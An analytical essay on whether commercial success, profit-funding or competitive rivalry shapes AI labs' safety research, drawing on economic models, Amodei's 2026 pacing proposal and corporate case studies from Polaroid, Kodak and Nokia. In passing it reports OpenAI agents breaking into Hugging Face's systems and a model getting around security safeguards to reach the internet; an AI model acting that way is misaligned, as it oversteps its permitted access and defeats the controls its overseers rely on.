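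Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, sets out the company's mission in legal terms. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because that purpose includes developing advanced AI, the company need not treat stronger models only as a means to safety research. Mowshowitz reads the rest of the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI faster, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses to reassure investors, so the tone is weak evidence of how Anthropic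 will behave, but the document does show which promises the company was prepared to make to them.

The argument from access gives a sound reason for safety researchers to want to work at a frontier lab, but it sets no minimum for how many of them the lab should employ or how much computing power they should get. A lab that gives its safety team 1% of its research compute satisfies the argument as fully as one that gives 20%. Revenue also hasn't always been necessary for safety research. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, when investors were funding the company, and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

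The argument could also justify any commercial decision, since every sale helps pay for the next model. Anthropic saw part of this problem in 2023, when it warned that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. *Two Anthropics*, an essay published on a commentator's website, accepts that the company's mission requires frontier models but argues that commercial scale increasingly brings that mission into conflict with revenue and customers. To make the view that profits pay for safety testable, its supporters would need to say what a safety-minded lab would refuse to sell. *Two Anthropics* gives one example, Anthropic's refusal to relax its restrictions on military use, which led to a dispute over government contracts and a court fight. The refusal shows that Anthropic doesn't always put revenue first, but it concerned how a customer could use the model,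 not how hard the company looks for unknown failures.

### What business customers pay for

If customers will pay more for a safer model, a lab doesn't have to choose between safety and revenue. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, found "synergies" between the company's safety research and what large businesses wanted to buy. An executive at the software company Salesforce said its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Many business customers also felt that Claude was harder to trick into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech.

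Amodei also argues that companies that serve consumers tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. Companies that sell to businesses, he says, have less reason to do this. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, but the point is plausible. If he is right, the same amount of revenue could encourage different habits at different labs, depending on whether it comes from consumers or businesses.

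It is hard to tell how much of the demand is for safety. Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its better performance at tasks they care about, above all writing software. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said customers want a model that rarely makes things up and does what they ask. Customers can check these forms of product safety within days. A bank that uses Claude to summarise contracts gains nothing it can measure when Anthropic searches the model for hidden goals. If Claude helps another user make a virus, the bank is no worse off than anyone else.

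Customers' willingness to pay could also decline. When Kahn wrote, rival models were considerably cheaper than Claude, and he thought businesses might stop paying extra as the performance gap narrowed. An IBM executive told him that a product IBM had built partly on Claude would probably have been too expensive if IBM had used only Claude.

### A model of who invests

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety a market of this kind would pay for. A single provider supplies a language model to at least two "downstream" firms, which build competing products on it. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Everyone maximises profit, and they act in this order:

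1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

Accidents cost the downstream firms money, through fines or lost reputation, but in the main version they cost the provider nothing directly. A firm's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/*E*^*β*, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* measures how expensive accidents are. *E* is the effective amount of safety training, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If *β* is 1, doubling *E* halves the cost of accidents. *E* equals *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the firm's own training and *n* is the provider's. When *n* = 1, the provider has added none. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's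 general-purpose data suit each firm's task less well than the firm's own.

Downstream firms invest more than would maximise the profits of the whole industry, including the provider's. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from competitors. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's incentive to cut costs is (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*) times as strong as the industry's, where *m* is the number of firms and *γ* measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five firms and a *γ* of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If *β* is 1, effective training rises with the square root of the incentive, so these firms aim for about 53% more of it than would maximise industry profit.

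That is a low standard, because an industry's profits can be highest when it spends little on safety. Tsoy also calculates the level that would be best for the firms, the provider and consumers together, though this calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The five firms in this example fall slightly short of that level, and if there are only two firms, they never exceed it. More competition can reduce the total amount of safety training, because each firm sells less and earns smaller profits, and so gains less from lowering its costs. In that respect, the model supports the view that profits pay for safety.

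The provider's training, by contrast, makes every customer's product safer at once, so its value to the industry grows with the number of customers. But the provider earns only fees, and each customer bargains to keep part of the benefit. Suppose bargaining gives the provider half the benefit, the fee is a flat subscription and *ρ* is 0.5. As long as the customers also do some safety training of their own, the provider then chooses an *n* only a quarter as large as the one that would maximise industry profit (0.5² = 0.25). The shortfall is larger if the provider charges by the amount of text processed. The customers would together be willing to pay for more training, but their separate negotiations don't bring this about. Tsoy finds that in this case a moderate legal minimum for the provider would raise the industry's total profit.

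The shortfall isn't inevitable. If the customers do no safety training and the provider has a strong bargaining position, the provider may invest more in safety than the industry would choose. The main model has only one provider, so it leaves out competition between frontier labs.

Most importantly for foresight, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training increases. His formulas still suggest that if a danger costs the downstream firms nothing, *b* is zero and neither the provider nor its customers invest in safety. The provider in the model cares about safety only because customers will pay for it. A real lab may have other motives, but it would have to act on them against its commercial interest, or at least without a commercial incentive.

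### Safety research that improves the product

Defenders can reply that this draws too sharp a line between what sells and what protects people from future dangers. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give more like the ones they prefer. It made chatbots far more useful, and some people concerned with AI safety doubted that it was "really" safety research, but Anthropic insisted that it was. Several of the company's later methods depended on it, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, and automated searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. A more honest model can also help researchers with safety work. Anthropic added that showing developers how safety research makes models more valuable might encourage them to invest more in it, including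 in looking for failures.

So profitable safety work can make possible other safety work that nobody would buy. The earlier bank example may also be too pessimistic. Kahn notes that businesses care about some of the same questions as Anthropic's researchers, such as why a model produces a particular answer. A tool built to find hidden goals by examining a model's internal workings might later help a customer understand an error.

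Profits pay for safety research most reliably if AI is fairly easy to make safe, which is also when a catastrophe is least likely. Anthropic distinguishes "alignment capabilities", meaning methods that make models more helpful and honest, from "alignment science", which examines whether those methods really work and where they fail. Research on alignment capabilities is often commercially valuable. If making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, this research may matter most, and customers will have paid for much of it. If the problem is hard, developers will depend more on alignment science, whose findings are often unwelcome to a company with a model to sell. If it is nearly impossible, the most valuable result would be a strong case for halting the development of advanced AI, which no customer of a frontier lab has a commercial reason to pay for.

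### More to lose

A company worth a trillion dollars has more reason to avoid a disaster than one worth ten billion. Suppose a disaster would do $5 trillion of harm and destroy the company responsible, and a precaution would lower the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $10 million to shareholders of the smaller company, $1 billion to shareholders of the larger one and $5 billion to society. If it costs $500 million, only the larger company has a financial reason to pay. If it costs $3 billion, society would gain $2 billion, but neither company has a financial reason to pay because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

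The effect of company size also depends on the type of precaution. Designing a test costs about the same at any company, so a larger one should be more willing to pay for it. But the cost of delaying a release grows with the business. If a delay costs 1% of a company's value, it costs the smaller company $100 million and the larger one $10 billion. In each case that is ten times what the precaution is worth to shareholders, so both would refuse. On this reasoning, successful labs should do more safety research than small ones but be no more willing to act on a worrying result if doing so delays a release.

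The calculation also uses the true reduction in danger, but managers act on their own estimate. If success has made them overconfident, as Levinthal and March would expect, they might value a precaution at a tenth of its worth. The larger company would then value the test at $100 million instead of $1 billion, and would reject it if it cost $500 million. These figures are invented, so accident rates at profitable firms in other industries are a better guide to which effect is stronger.

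### Shares that pay for work outside the labs

The last mechanism is donations by the labs' founders and employees, which don't require the labs to spend anything. Once a company lists on the stock market, these shareholders can more easily sell their shares and give away some of the money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Berger expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. The forecast assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic did so in November, but OpenAI has not.

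The $40 billion covers giving to every cause, and Berger presents it as a projection, not a commitment. Still, a thousandth of it would more than replace the $36 million grant that Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety group that Coefficient Giving supports, runs on. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

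Donors can also pay for research that customers never would, so this mechanism avoids the main weakness of the argument from customer demand. But Stan points out that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on their valuations. A serious accident could lower AI share prices, and with them donors' wealth, just when outside investigators had the most to do. Donors who still hold shares might also hesitate to fund research that could delay a profitable model, though a foundation that has already sold its shares is freer to fund it.

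More giving of this kind would increase the total effort to anticipate failure, but it wouldn't show that the labs had kept up their own work. A lab might cut that work on the grounds that outsiders were now doing it. Outsiders can't replace all of a lab's work, because they need permission to examine models and systems it hasn't released. Redwood could investigate OpenAI's agents because OpenAI had asked it to.

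## The view that rivalry, not success, squeezes safety

People who blame rivalry when labs neglect to anticipate failures think competitive pressure matters more than whether a lab makes money. If a competitor may release a better model next month, any lab, rich or poor, risks falling behind if it spends that month looking for unseen failures. A struggling lab might neglect this work more than a profitable one, since it needs a breakthrough to stay in business and has less to lose if something goes wrong.

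*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's decision to cut safety testing and release sooner could put pressure on others to do the same. A competitor's breakthrough can also lead labs to cut short planned evaluations. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that governments approve frontier models before release, gives the example of OpenAI pressing its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. But an overconfident company might rush its tests too, so the example doesn't show that rivalry was the reason.

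### When only first place pays

The second model in March's 1991 article is about organisations that compete for first place. Each organisation's performance is a random draw from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the highest draw wins. If all the distributions are the same, an organisation with *N* rivals wins with probability 1/(*N* + 1). March asked what happens when one organisation's distribution has a different average or spread.

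Against a single rival, the organisation with the higher average performance always has a better than even chance of winning, however much its performance varies. Variation matters more as the number of rivals grows, because the winner has to beat the best of them and a good performance seldom does. As the number of rivals grows without limit, the average stops mattering.

Suppose every rival's draw has an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, while one lab's draw has an average of −0.2 and a spread of 1.5. The lab beats a single rival with probability Φ(−0.2/√(1.5² + 1²)), or about 46%, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a rival's draw falls below *x*. If the lab draws *x*, it beats *N* rivals when all of their draws fall below *x*, which has probability Φ(*x*)^*N*. Averaging that probability over the lab's possible draws gives the third column of the table. The last column is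 for a lab with the same average of −0.2 but a spread of 1.

| Rivals | Even chance | Average −0.2, spread 1.5 | Average −0.2, spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.6% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 32.8% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| 9 | 10% | 14.8% | 7.3% |

The erratic lab is at a disadvantage against one or two rivals, but against nine it is about one and a half times as likely to win as an ordinary competitor.

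The last column shows the effect of safety work that slows a lab without improving its best outcome. Such work reduces the lab's chance of winning by about a ninth against one rival and by more than a quarter against nine. Work that only prevents bad outcomes barely improves a lab's chances in a crowded race. For example, raising a draw from −1 to 0 improves the chance of beating nine rivals from about 1 in 16 million to only 1 in 512.

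Weaker competitors have the most reason to gamble. A lab with an average of −1 and a spread of 1 beats a single ordinary rival 24% of the time. If it accepts a lower average of −1.2 for a spread of 1.5, it wins 25% of the time, although the same trade would hurt a lab that started level with its rival. March expected weaker organisations to make such trades and so force their more talented competitors to do the same. This argument is the best theoretical reason to think that a struggling lab would neglect foresight more than a rich one.

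The model also explains why successful labs keep exploring new capabilities, which is hard to explain on the crowding-out view. March saw competition for first place as counteracting the tendency of experience to eliminate exploration. A race rewards labs for trying a bold training method that might produce a much better AI model, but not for searching for hidden dangers, even in new ways.

This argument depends on how much of the prize goes to the winner. OpenAI trails Anthropic in revenue but still takes in billions of dollars a quarter, so second place currently pays very well. March noted that widely varying results hurt competitors who mainly want to avoid finishing near the bottom. A lab whose managers most fear causing a disaster would therefore value reliability. First place matters more if the first lab to build a sufficiently powerful AI can use it to pull away from everyone else.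 *Certified Safe* attributes the harmful competition mainly to the enormous reward that developers expect for being first to reach economically valuable general AI.

### Harm to people outside the race

A negative externality is a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *Certified Safe* applies the idea to AI, pointing out that large-scale risks are spread across whole populations while developers collect most of the rewards. In a race, this can lead labs to skip a precaution even if each lab would prefer that they all took it.

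Here is an invented case. Two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both take a precaution or both skip it, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a lab that skips it alone has a 60% chance. Each lab that skips it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each lab 100 and everyone else 2,000. A lab's expected results are:

| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
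|---|---|---|
| Lab takes the precaution | 50 | 38 |
| Lab skips it | 58 | 46 |

A lab gains 8 by skipping the precaution, whatever its rival does. So both skip it and get 46 each instead of 50, while outsiders lose 80 on average. The calculation doesn't include either lab's revenue or assume that either lab underestimates the danger. An agreement that both could trust would gain each lab 4 and outsiders 80, so executives can sincerely want a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone.

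The result depends on the numbers, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome. In the example, a lab would take the precaution on its own if it expected to pay more than 500 for a catastrophe, but that is five times the prize, and no company can pay more than its own worth. A larger prize makes the problem worse. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that investors are set to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and that labs will have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on it. The whole industry's success can therefore intensify the rivalry even if no single lab has become complacent.

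Experts disagree about how strong the pressure is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one respondent predicts that market forces will push firms to release models even when they privately think outsized harms are probable. Another suggests that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the public and regulatory backlash. That fear gives labs a reason to restrain themselves and to want their rivals restrained too, since a backlash would probably hit all of them.

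### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute. He called for action now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

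By pacing, Amodei meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He did not mean a halt to training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
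3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including some way of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two need agreement from competitors or governments, as the rivalry view would predict. Amodei wrote that coordination would allow more time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the call too, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI &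 Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. President Trump said he would not slow AI down, Mills reported.

Competition from China limits how far American labs can slow down by agreement among themselves. Amodei accepted that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He also thought that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. In a later essay, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he estimated that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, an agreement among American labs could provide at most about half of the time he would like. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that hold China back, such as the ban, which Anthropic supports, on selling it the most advanced chips.

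Anthropic had previously explained why it would not pause alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the wider deliberation that was missing. This is a clear statement of the rivalry argument, and it also serves the interests of a company that would rather not stop.

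Then Anthropic slowed down alone, to a limited extent. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses any frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

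Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. Some unilateral delays are evidently possible despite rivalry, but six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would help.

### Whom a slowdown would benefit

Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei asked them to slow down, which made many people suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. All of his proposals benefit Anthropic, Karpf writes, partly because they would require other companies to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts the outside evaluators would be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors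 because the law requires it. Evaluators who earn far less than the lab staff they work beside may end up applying for jobs there.

Others suspect that the leading labs want protection from cheaper competitors. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheap, downloadable Chinese models erode their commercial edge. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, makes the milder point that a lab's proposal for pacing may be sincere and still benefit the lab strategically.

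Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also wants any federal law to let states impose stricter rules in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points but writes that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it requires a short-term sacrifice.

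The endorsements don't settle the matter. A slowdown might leave Musk's and Altman's labs behind Anthropic, so they had little reason to protect its lead. But they too would gain from rules that burden smaller competitors, and Musk's company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Berkowitz adds that the industry may have hoped to avoid a harsher crackdown by publicly putting safety first, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. On the evening of the announcement, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, the call was probably a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets that challenge, because it slows the company and binds nobody else.

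Amodei also disputes the assumption that competition must reduce safety. He describes a "race to the top", in which labs copy one another's good practices to attract staff, customers and favourable coverage. When people take a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own recollection, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety. However, Amodei thinks it works best for the leading company, so a lab that wants the most influence over others' safety practices also has to compete for the lead in AI. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly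 inadequate.

### How to tell rivalry from success

A lab with a wide lead is the most useful case for telling the two views apart. In March's model, a lab with an average of 1 and a spread of 1 beats a single ordinary rival 76% of the time. Cutting its spread to 0.5 with the same average raises that to 81%. A clear leader can therefore be careful without hurting its chances, and may even improve them. Against nine rivals, it would need a larger lead for this to hold, roughly 1.5, because the best of the nine scores about that on average. So if rivalry is what squeezes safety, a lab should invest more in foresight as its lead widens, whereas the crowding-out view predicts that it will invest less.

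But a rich leader that spent heavily on foresight would also fit the view that profits pay for safety. Separating all three views takes labs in different positions. In their simplest forms, the views predict the following levels of effort:

| Position of the lab | Success crowds out foresight | Profits pay for it | Rivalry squeezes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and far ahead | Low | High | High |
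| Rich and in a close race | Low | High | Low |
| Poor and in a close race | High | Low | Low |
| Poor with no close rival | High | Low | High |

In late 2026, Anthropic was rich and, by Amodei's account, in a close race. Only the profits view predicts a high level of safety effort under those conditions. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that along with the delay, the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. This move counts against simple versions of both the crowding-out view and the rivalry view. But it is only one episode, and it followed months of public alarm and threats of legislation. Some of the new work also protects Anthropic's business, since a thief who copied the weights could compete with it. Figures for how the labs divide their computing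 power would be better evidence, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic considers such figures among the easiest to verify.

Like success, a wide lead must be defined in advance. Otherwise, a supporter of the rivalry view could explain any neglect of safety by saying the leader felt threatened. A lab may lead in revenue but not in capability, and its managers may know about a competitor's unreleased model when outsiders don't. Investors who expect constant growth could also keep a leader racing, unless its founders hold enough votes to overrule them.

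Managers' beliefs offer another way to tell the two views apart. On the crowding-out view, success should make managers underestimate the danger, but under rivalry they may see it clearly and carry on because they expect others to. Amodei's public warnings became more urgent during Anthropic's most profitable year, which fits rivalry better. So does the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024 and has since given talks to employees at the labs. He told Mills that people inside the companies continually discuss whether they should stop. Neither man is a neutral witness, and a chief executive who warns the public may still be too confident about his own company's models.

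Timing may be easier to observe. Confidence should build slowly over several good years, but a rival can catch up with one release. If a lab cut its foresight work within weeks of a competitor's breakthrough and restored it after regaining the lead, that would be strong evidence for rivalry. A coordinated slowdown would be an even better test, since it would ease the race without making any lab poorer. If rivalry is the cause, the labs should then do more to anticipate failure, including work that the agreement doesn't require.

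## Whether successful companies in other industries missed threats they could have seen

Researchers who studied Polaroid, Kodak and Nokia closely found that each company saw the threat from a new technology years before it did serious damage, although the three are usually cited as companies that grew too comfortable to notice. Polaroid and Kodak were pioneers of digital photography. These cases don't fit the simplest version of the crowding-out view, in which success weakens a company's search for new technology. The companies did search, but they failed to make a lasting business out of what they found.

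### Polaroid

Polaroid led the market in instant photography. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how the company responded to digital imaging. The main dates and figures here come from Davies's lecture slides in *Technology and Strategy*, which draw on that study. Polaroid's sales grew 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. It formed a digital imaging group in 1981 and opened a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Digital imaging took more than 40% of its research and development spending by 1989 and 66% by 1996.

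Polaroid probably wasn't complacent about digital photography, since it spent two thirds of its R&D money on the technology even though it threatened the company's main product. But Polaroid didn't launch its PDC-2000 digital camera until 1996, at roughly $3,000 to $5,000, and in 1997 more than 90% of its revenue still came from established products.

The obstacle was senior managers' beliefs about how to make money. Polaroid earned its profits on film rather than cameras, and a digital camera uses no film. The company also believed that great products create their own market, so it saw little need for conventional market research. Tripsas and Gavetti conclude that managers' understanding of their business directed what the company searched for as well as what it sold. Polaroid's engineers explored digital technology thoroughly, but its managers paid much less attention to who would buy the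 results and how Polaroid would profit.

Their belief had some basis. Polaroid later ranked second to Sony in digital camera sales, according to InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*, but Polaroid's chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, said there was "very little profit in selling cameras". By Davies's account, digital imaging lost $120–130 million. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported a loss of $190 million in a single year for a division that included medical imaging and graphic arts. DiCamillo withheld further R&D money from those two units until the company had reviewed them. Polaroid had funded its exploration from profits, as the slack argument predicts, and put that exploration at risk when the division lost money.

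Polaroid therefore had foresight about the technology and failed to act on it in time, much like the simulated companies in *Frontier Autolab*.

### Kodak

Kodak dominated amateur photography for most of a century and spent heavily on research throughout. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025) calculate in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* that the company spent more than 5% of its revenue on R&D between 1966 and 2006, a total of $28.7 billion. In 1972 it assigned 22 researchers to work on electronic image sensors. Three years later one of its engineers, Steve Sasson, built the first portable digital camera.

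Kodak's managers chose not to sell Sasson's prototype. They doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, and they thought the pictures were too coarse and the camera too expensive. They were right about the market for a long time, though people often cite their decision as proof that they missed the threat. Sony's 1981 prototype recorded about 280,000 pixels, while a frame of 35 mm film held the equivalent of about 10 million, and Sony took another six years to bring the camera to market. Digital cameras didn't outsell film cameras until 27 years after Sasson's prototype, in 2002.

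Sony's demonstration made Kodak's senior managers take digital photography seriously. Kodak built the first megapixel sensor in 1986 and sold 974 professional digital cameras between 1991 and 1994, at $20,000 or more each. It also designed a cheaper model that Apple sold under its own name. One securities analyst estimated Kodak's operating losses on electronic photography at $200–400 million a year. Its digital camera business didn't break even until 2003. Kodak led the American market for digital cameras in 2004 and 2005, but smartphones soon made most such cameras unnecessary. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

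Vinokurova and Kapoor accept that habit and the wish to protect film probably affected some decisions, but they put more weight on the standard Kodak used to judge new businesses. Film had been so profitable that almost nothing else compared well with it. Kodak also tried photocopiers, which barely broke even after decades of investment, and medicines, borrowing heavily to buy a drug company for $5.1 billion in 1988. By 1991 its health division brought in a quarter of its earnings. Kodak still sold the drug business in 1994, because film alone couldn't generate enough cash to support everything else. Past success harmed Kodak by raising the return managers expected from new businesses.

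Willy Shih, who joined Kodak in 1997 and ran its digital division, writes in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* that senior leaders constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film. They kept quiet in public for fear of hastening film's decline, and critics mistook their silence for ignorance. The deeper problem was that digital cameras were easier to make than film. Film is extremely hard to make, so Kodak had only two serious competitors, but a good engineer could assemble a digital camera from parts that anyone could buy, and Kodak's skills in chemistry were of little use in that market.

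Shih does describe some internal resistance. Managers from the film business wanted to move into the new division or control how it sold its products, and Kodak merged the digital and film divisions in 2003. He also admits one failure of foresight: management didn't fully see how digital photography would affect printing. Kodak later staked much of its future on inkjet printers, just as people began to share pictures on their phones.

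Shih is defending a business he helped to run, and he was not at Kodak during the years when it might have had more room to change course. Stephen Waybright, who worked there from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, pointed to that earlier period in a comment on Shih's article. But Vinokurova and Kapoor, who cover those years, also reject the idea that Kodak simply failed to notice the threat.

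### Nokia

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) conducted 76 interviews, most with Nokia's managers and engineers, to find out why the company lost that lead. Nokia had known about the iPhone roughly a year in advance and had fairly good specifications for it. When a market review warned that Nokia had no touch-screen phones, the chief executive forwarded the warning and told his subordinates to act on it. According to a manager who worked closely with him, he then raised the subject at every executive group meeting.

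Nokia had plenty of money, but it favoured new phones over the software they ran on. It had 40 to 50 phone projects a year, and its product teams kept asking for changes to Symbian, the operating system, to suit particular models. The programmers never had time to rebuild Symbian properly. Executives knew they needed a replacement and that it would take years, but they also had quarterly sales targets to meet.

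Fear then kept bad news from reaching Nokia's executives. They were afraid of Apple, Google and their own investors, and demanded faster work. Middle managers promised dates they didn't believe in because they were afraid of the executives. One recalled a supervisor's instruction to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. An executive said that phones came out a year or two late, but that people in meetings always described them as a month or two from completion. As a result, nobody started an improvement that would take six months. The executives had little expertise in software and couldn't tell from a demonstration how much work remained. Nokia's first touch-screen phone arrived about a year and a half late, and the company's share of the smartphone market fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010.

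Success also contributed, mainly at lower levels of the company. Many middle managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked fast 3G data, and Nokia's older models were selling so well that some people asked why it should make touch-screen phones at all. Executives encouraged this confidence by belittling the iPhone in public. A few long-serving managers were rich enough not to fear for their jobs and spoke bluntly, but their superiors ignored them.

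The case gives some support to both the crowding-out view and the rivalry view. Strong sales reassured the middle managers, while competition led executives to favour the next phone over the next operating system. It is harder to say how much fear mattered compared with, for example, Nokia's weakness in software. Vuori and Huy interviewed people after the failure, when interviewees had reasons to blame their bosses, though documents from the time support much of what they said. Vuori and Huy also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers. 34 of the 37 who replied agreed, but people who accepted the account may have been more likely to reply.

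### Success and persistence across whole industries

Three cases can't show whether success usually makes companies slow to respond. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied American airlines and trucking firms over ten years that included deregulation, which ended many government controls on how they competed. The more successful a firm had been before the change, the more likely it was to keep its old strategy afterwards, and the performance of firms that did so declined.

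Audia and colleagues then ran a laboratory simulation to study how people were thinking. Participants who had done well were more satisfied, more confident that their strategy was right, and less inclined to seek information from critics. The last finding is the most relevant to safety foresight, because much of that work consists of seeking out unwelcome information.

Audia and colleagues review earlier studies that also found that success makes firms less likely to change. The studies covered furniture and software companies, 450 Californian hospitals, 67 semiconductor producers and radio stations. They are good evidence that success and persistence go together, but a successful organization, such as a hospital that does well, is usually right to carry on as it is.

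Researchers can't measure a competency trap directly without knowing what the neglected alternative would have earned. The closest they can get is to study sudden changes in an industry, when some firms switch strategies and others don't. Among railways after deregulation, savings and loan associations, and liberal arts colleges, those that kept their old strategies did worse than those that switched. But those that switched may also have had better managers, which could explain part of the difference.

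Deregulation was public, so firms did not need foresight to learn of it. These studies therefore show successful firms responding badly to a change they could see, as Nokia did. They provide less evidence about whether success stops firms from looking for dangers that are still hidden. Success also does not always lead to rigidity. Perini and colleagues (2024) find that different combinations of causes can lead managers either to cling to what worked before or to try something new.

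### Disruption theory and its critics

The best-known explanation for these failures comes from Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. In his theory of disruptive innovation, a leading company keeps improving its product for its best customers until the product offers more than most people need, and ignores a simpler, cheaper product that improves until it takes over the market. The leader could have responded, but the habits that made it successful kept it from doing so.

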